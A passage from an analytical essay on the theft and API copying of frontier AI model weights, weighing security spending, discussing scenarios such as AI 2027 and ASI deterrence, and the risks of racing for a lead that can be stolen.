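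Early spending on API defences may be good value because the most obvious accounts are fairly easy to block. Later spending will probably achieve less. If Anthropic's new defences work as well as it reports, its next $10 million may do more good protecting its weights and staff. A lab that still shows full reasoning traces should probably stop doing so first.

Some measures, such as sharing threat information, help against both copying and theft. A government could warn about a reseller's network as easily as about a recruited employee. In the study by Gekker and colleagues, sharing threat information ranked near the top for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

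Anthropic expects stronger API defences to make theft more attractive, but this would rarely be a reason not to defend against copying. If the defences saved 1.5 months, the yearly chance of theft would have to rise by 21 percentage points to cancel the benefit. The required rise falls to 5 points if a stolen model would make the thief's research five times as fast, so labs with such models have the most reason to secure their weights before closing off the API.

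### Scenarios that depend on stolen weights

*AI 2027* shows how one theft could matter more than years of copying. In the story, the American company OpenBrain develops Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's work on algorithms, and decides not to release it. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese spies already have access to OpenBrain's research secrets, but Beijing thinks it can steal the weights "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Beijing therefore waits for a better model and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

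That choice follows from applying the expected-loss formula to the thief's gain. Suppose China has a 60 percent chance of stealing a model worth seven months today, for an expected gain of 4.2 months. Waiting for a model worth 12 months gives a higher expected gain as long as the chance of success stays above 35 percent. A state with only one good opportunity may therefore wait for years, which is another reason the lack of known thefts is not very reassuring.

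In the scenario, OpenBrain detects the theft immediately, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centres. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. A calculation that counts only months of lead omits this escalation, although a military crisis could do far more harm than losing the lead.

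Some readers doubted that China would steal only one model, and one of the scenario's authors agreed that it could plausibly steal a later one too. Critics also argued that the scenario gives too little weight to distillation through the API, which might let China copy some of Agent-2's successors without another theft. Either further theft or distillation would make the American lead harder to keep. However, the scenario's authors have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for such advanced AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

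AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a very similar theft in a world with several leading American companies. China is again more than six months behind and steals Agent-2. The two stories share too much to be independent evidence that such a theft is likely, and a story's writers have to choose one outcome even if they think another is almost as probable.

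*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more concerned with sabotage. It expects great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A threatened state could attack the rival's data centres, first with hackers and if necessary with weapons, and the prospect of this should deter everyone from racing. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains that the strategy protects model weights mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. The strategy therefore emphasises misuse more than how many months one country leads another.

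Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for sabotage into three claims and examines the reasons for each. If the conclusion needs all three, it is less likely to be true than any one of them. For example, three independent claims that are each 70 percent likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true.

A state that expects to steal its rival's best model has less reason to bomb the data centre that trains it. If American labs made their weights almost impossible to steal, China might consider sabotage more seriously. The weights are still worth protecting, but this suggests that the United States should pair very strong security with some reassurance about how it would use its lead.

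### Racing for a lead that someone can steal

Anthropic argues in its paper that a long lead is good for safety. If Chinese labs are close behind, it says, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A lead of a year or more would give democracies time to set rules and a stronger position in talks with Beijing. Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends, but its argument about pressure is still plausible.

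However, the lead provides that time only while the United States keeps it. Suppose a lab can extend a seven-month lead to nine months by postponing its security work. With the seven-month lead, good security and a 5 percent chance of theft, its expected lead after a year is 6.65 months. With the nine-month lead and weaker security, its expected lead is larger only if the chance of theft is below 26 percent. Over three years, if a theft permanently eliminates the lead, that limit falls to about 13 percent a year, the low end of what most of Dean's workshop participants seemed to expect.

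Racing can also bring a dangerous capability to China sooner. Suppose that in June 2028 a careful American lab would develop an AI system capable of designing biological weapons, and Chinese developers would match it in January 2029. If the lab instead raced and finished in January 2028, and a spy stole the weights in February, China would have the system 11 months earlier.
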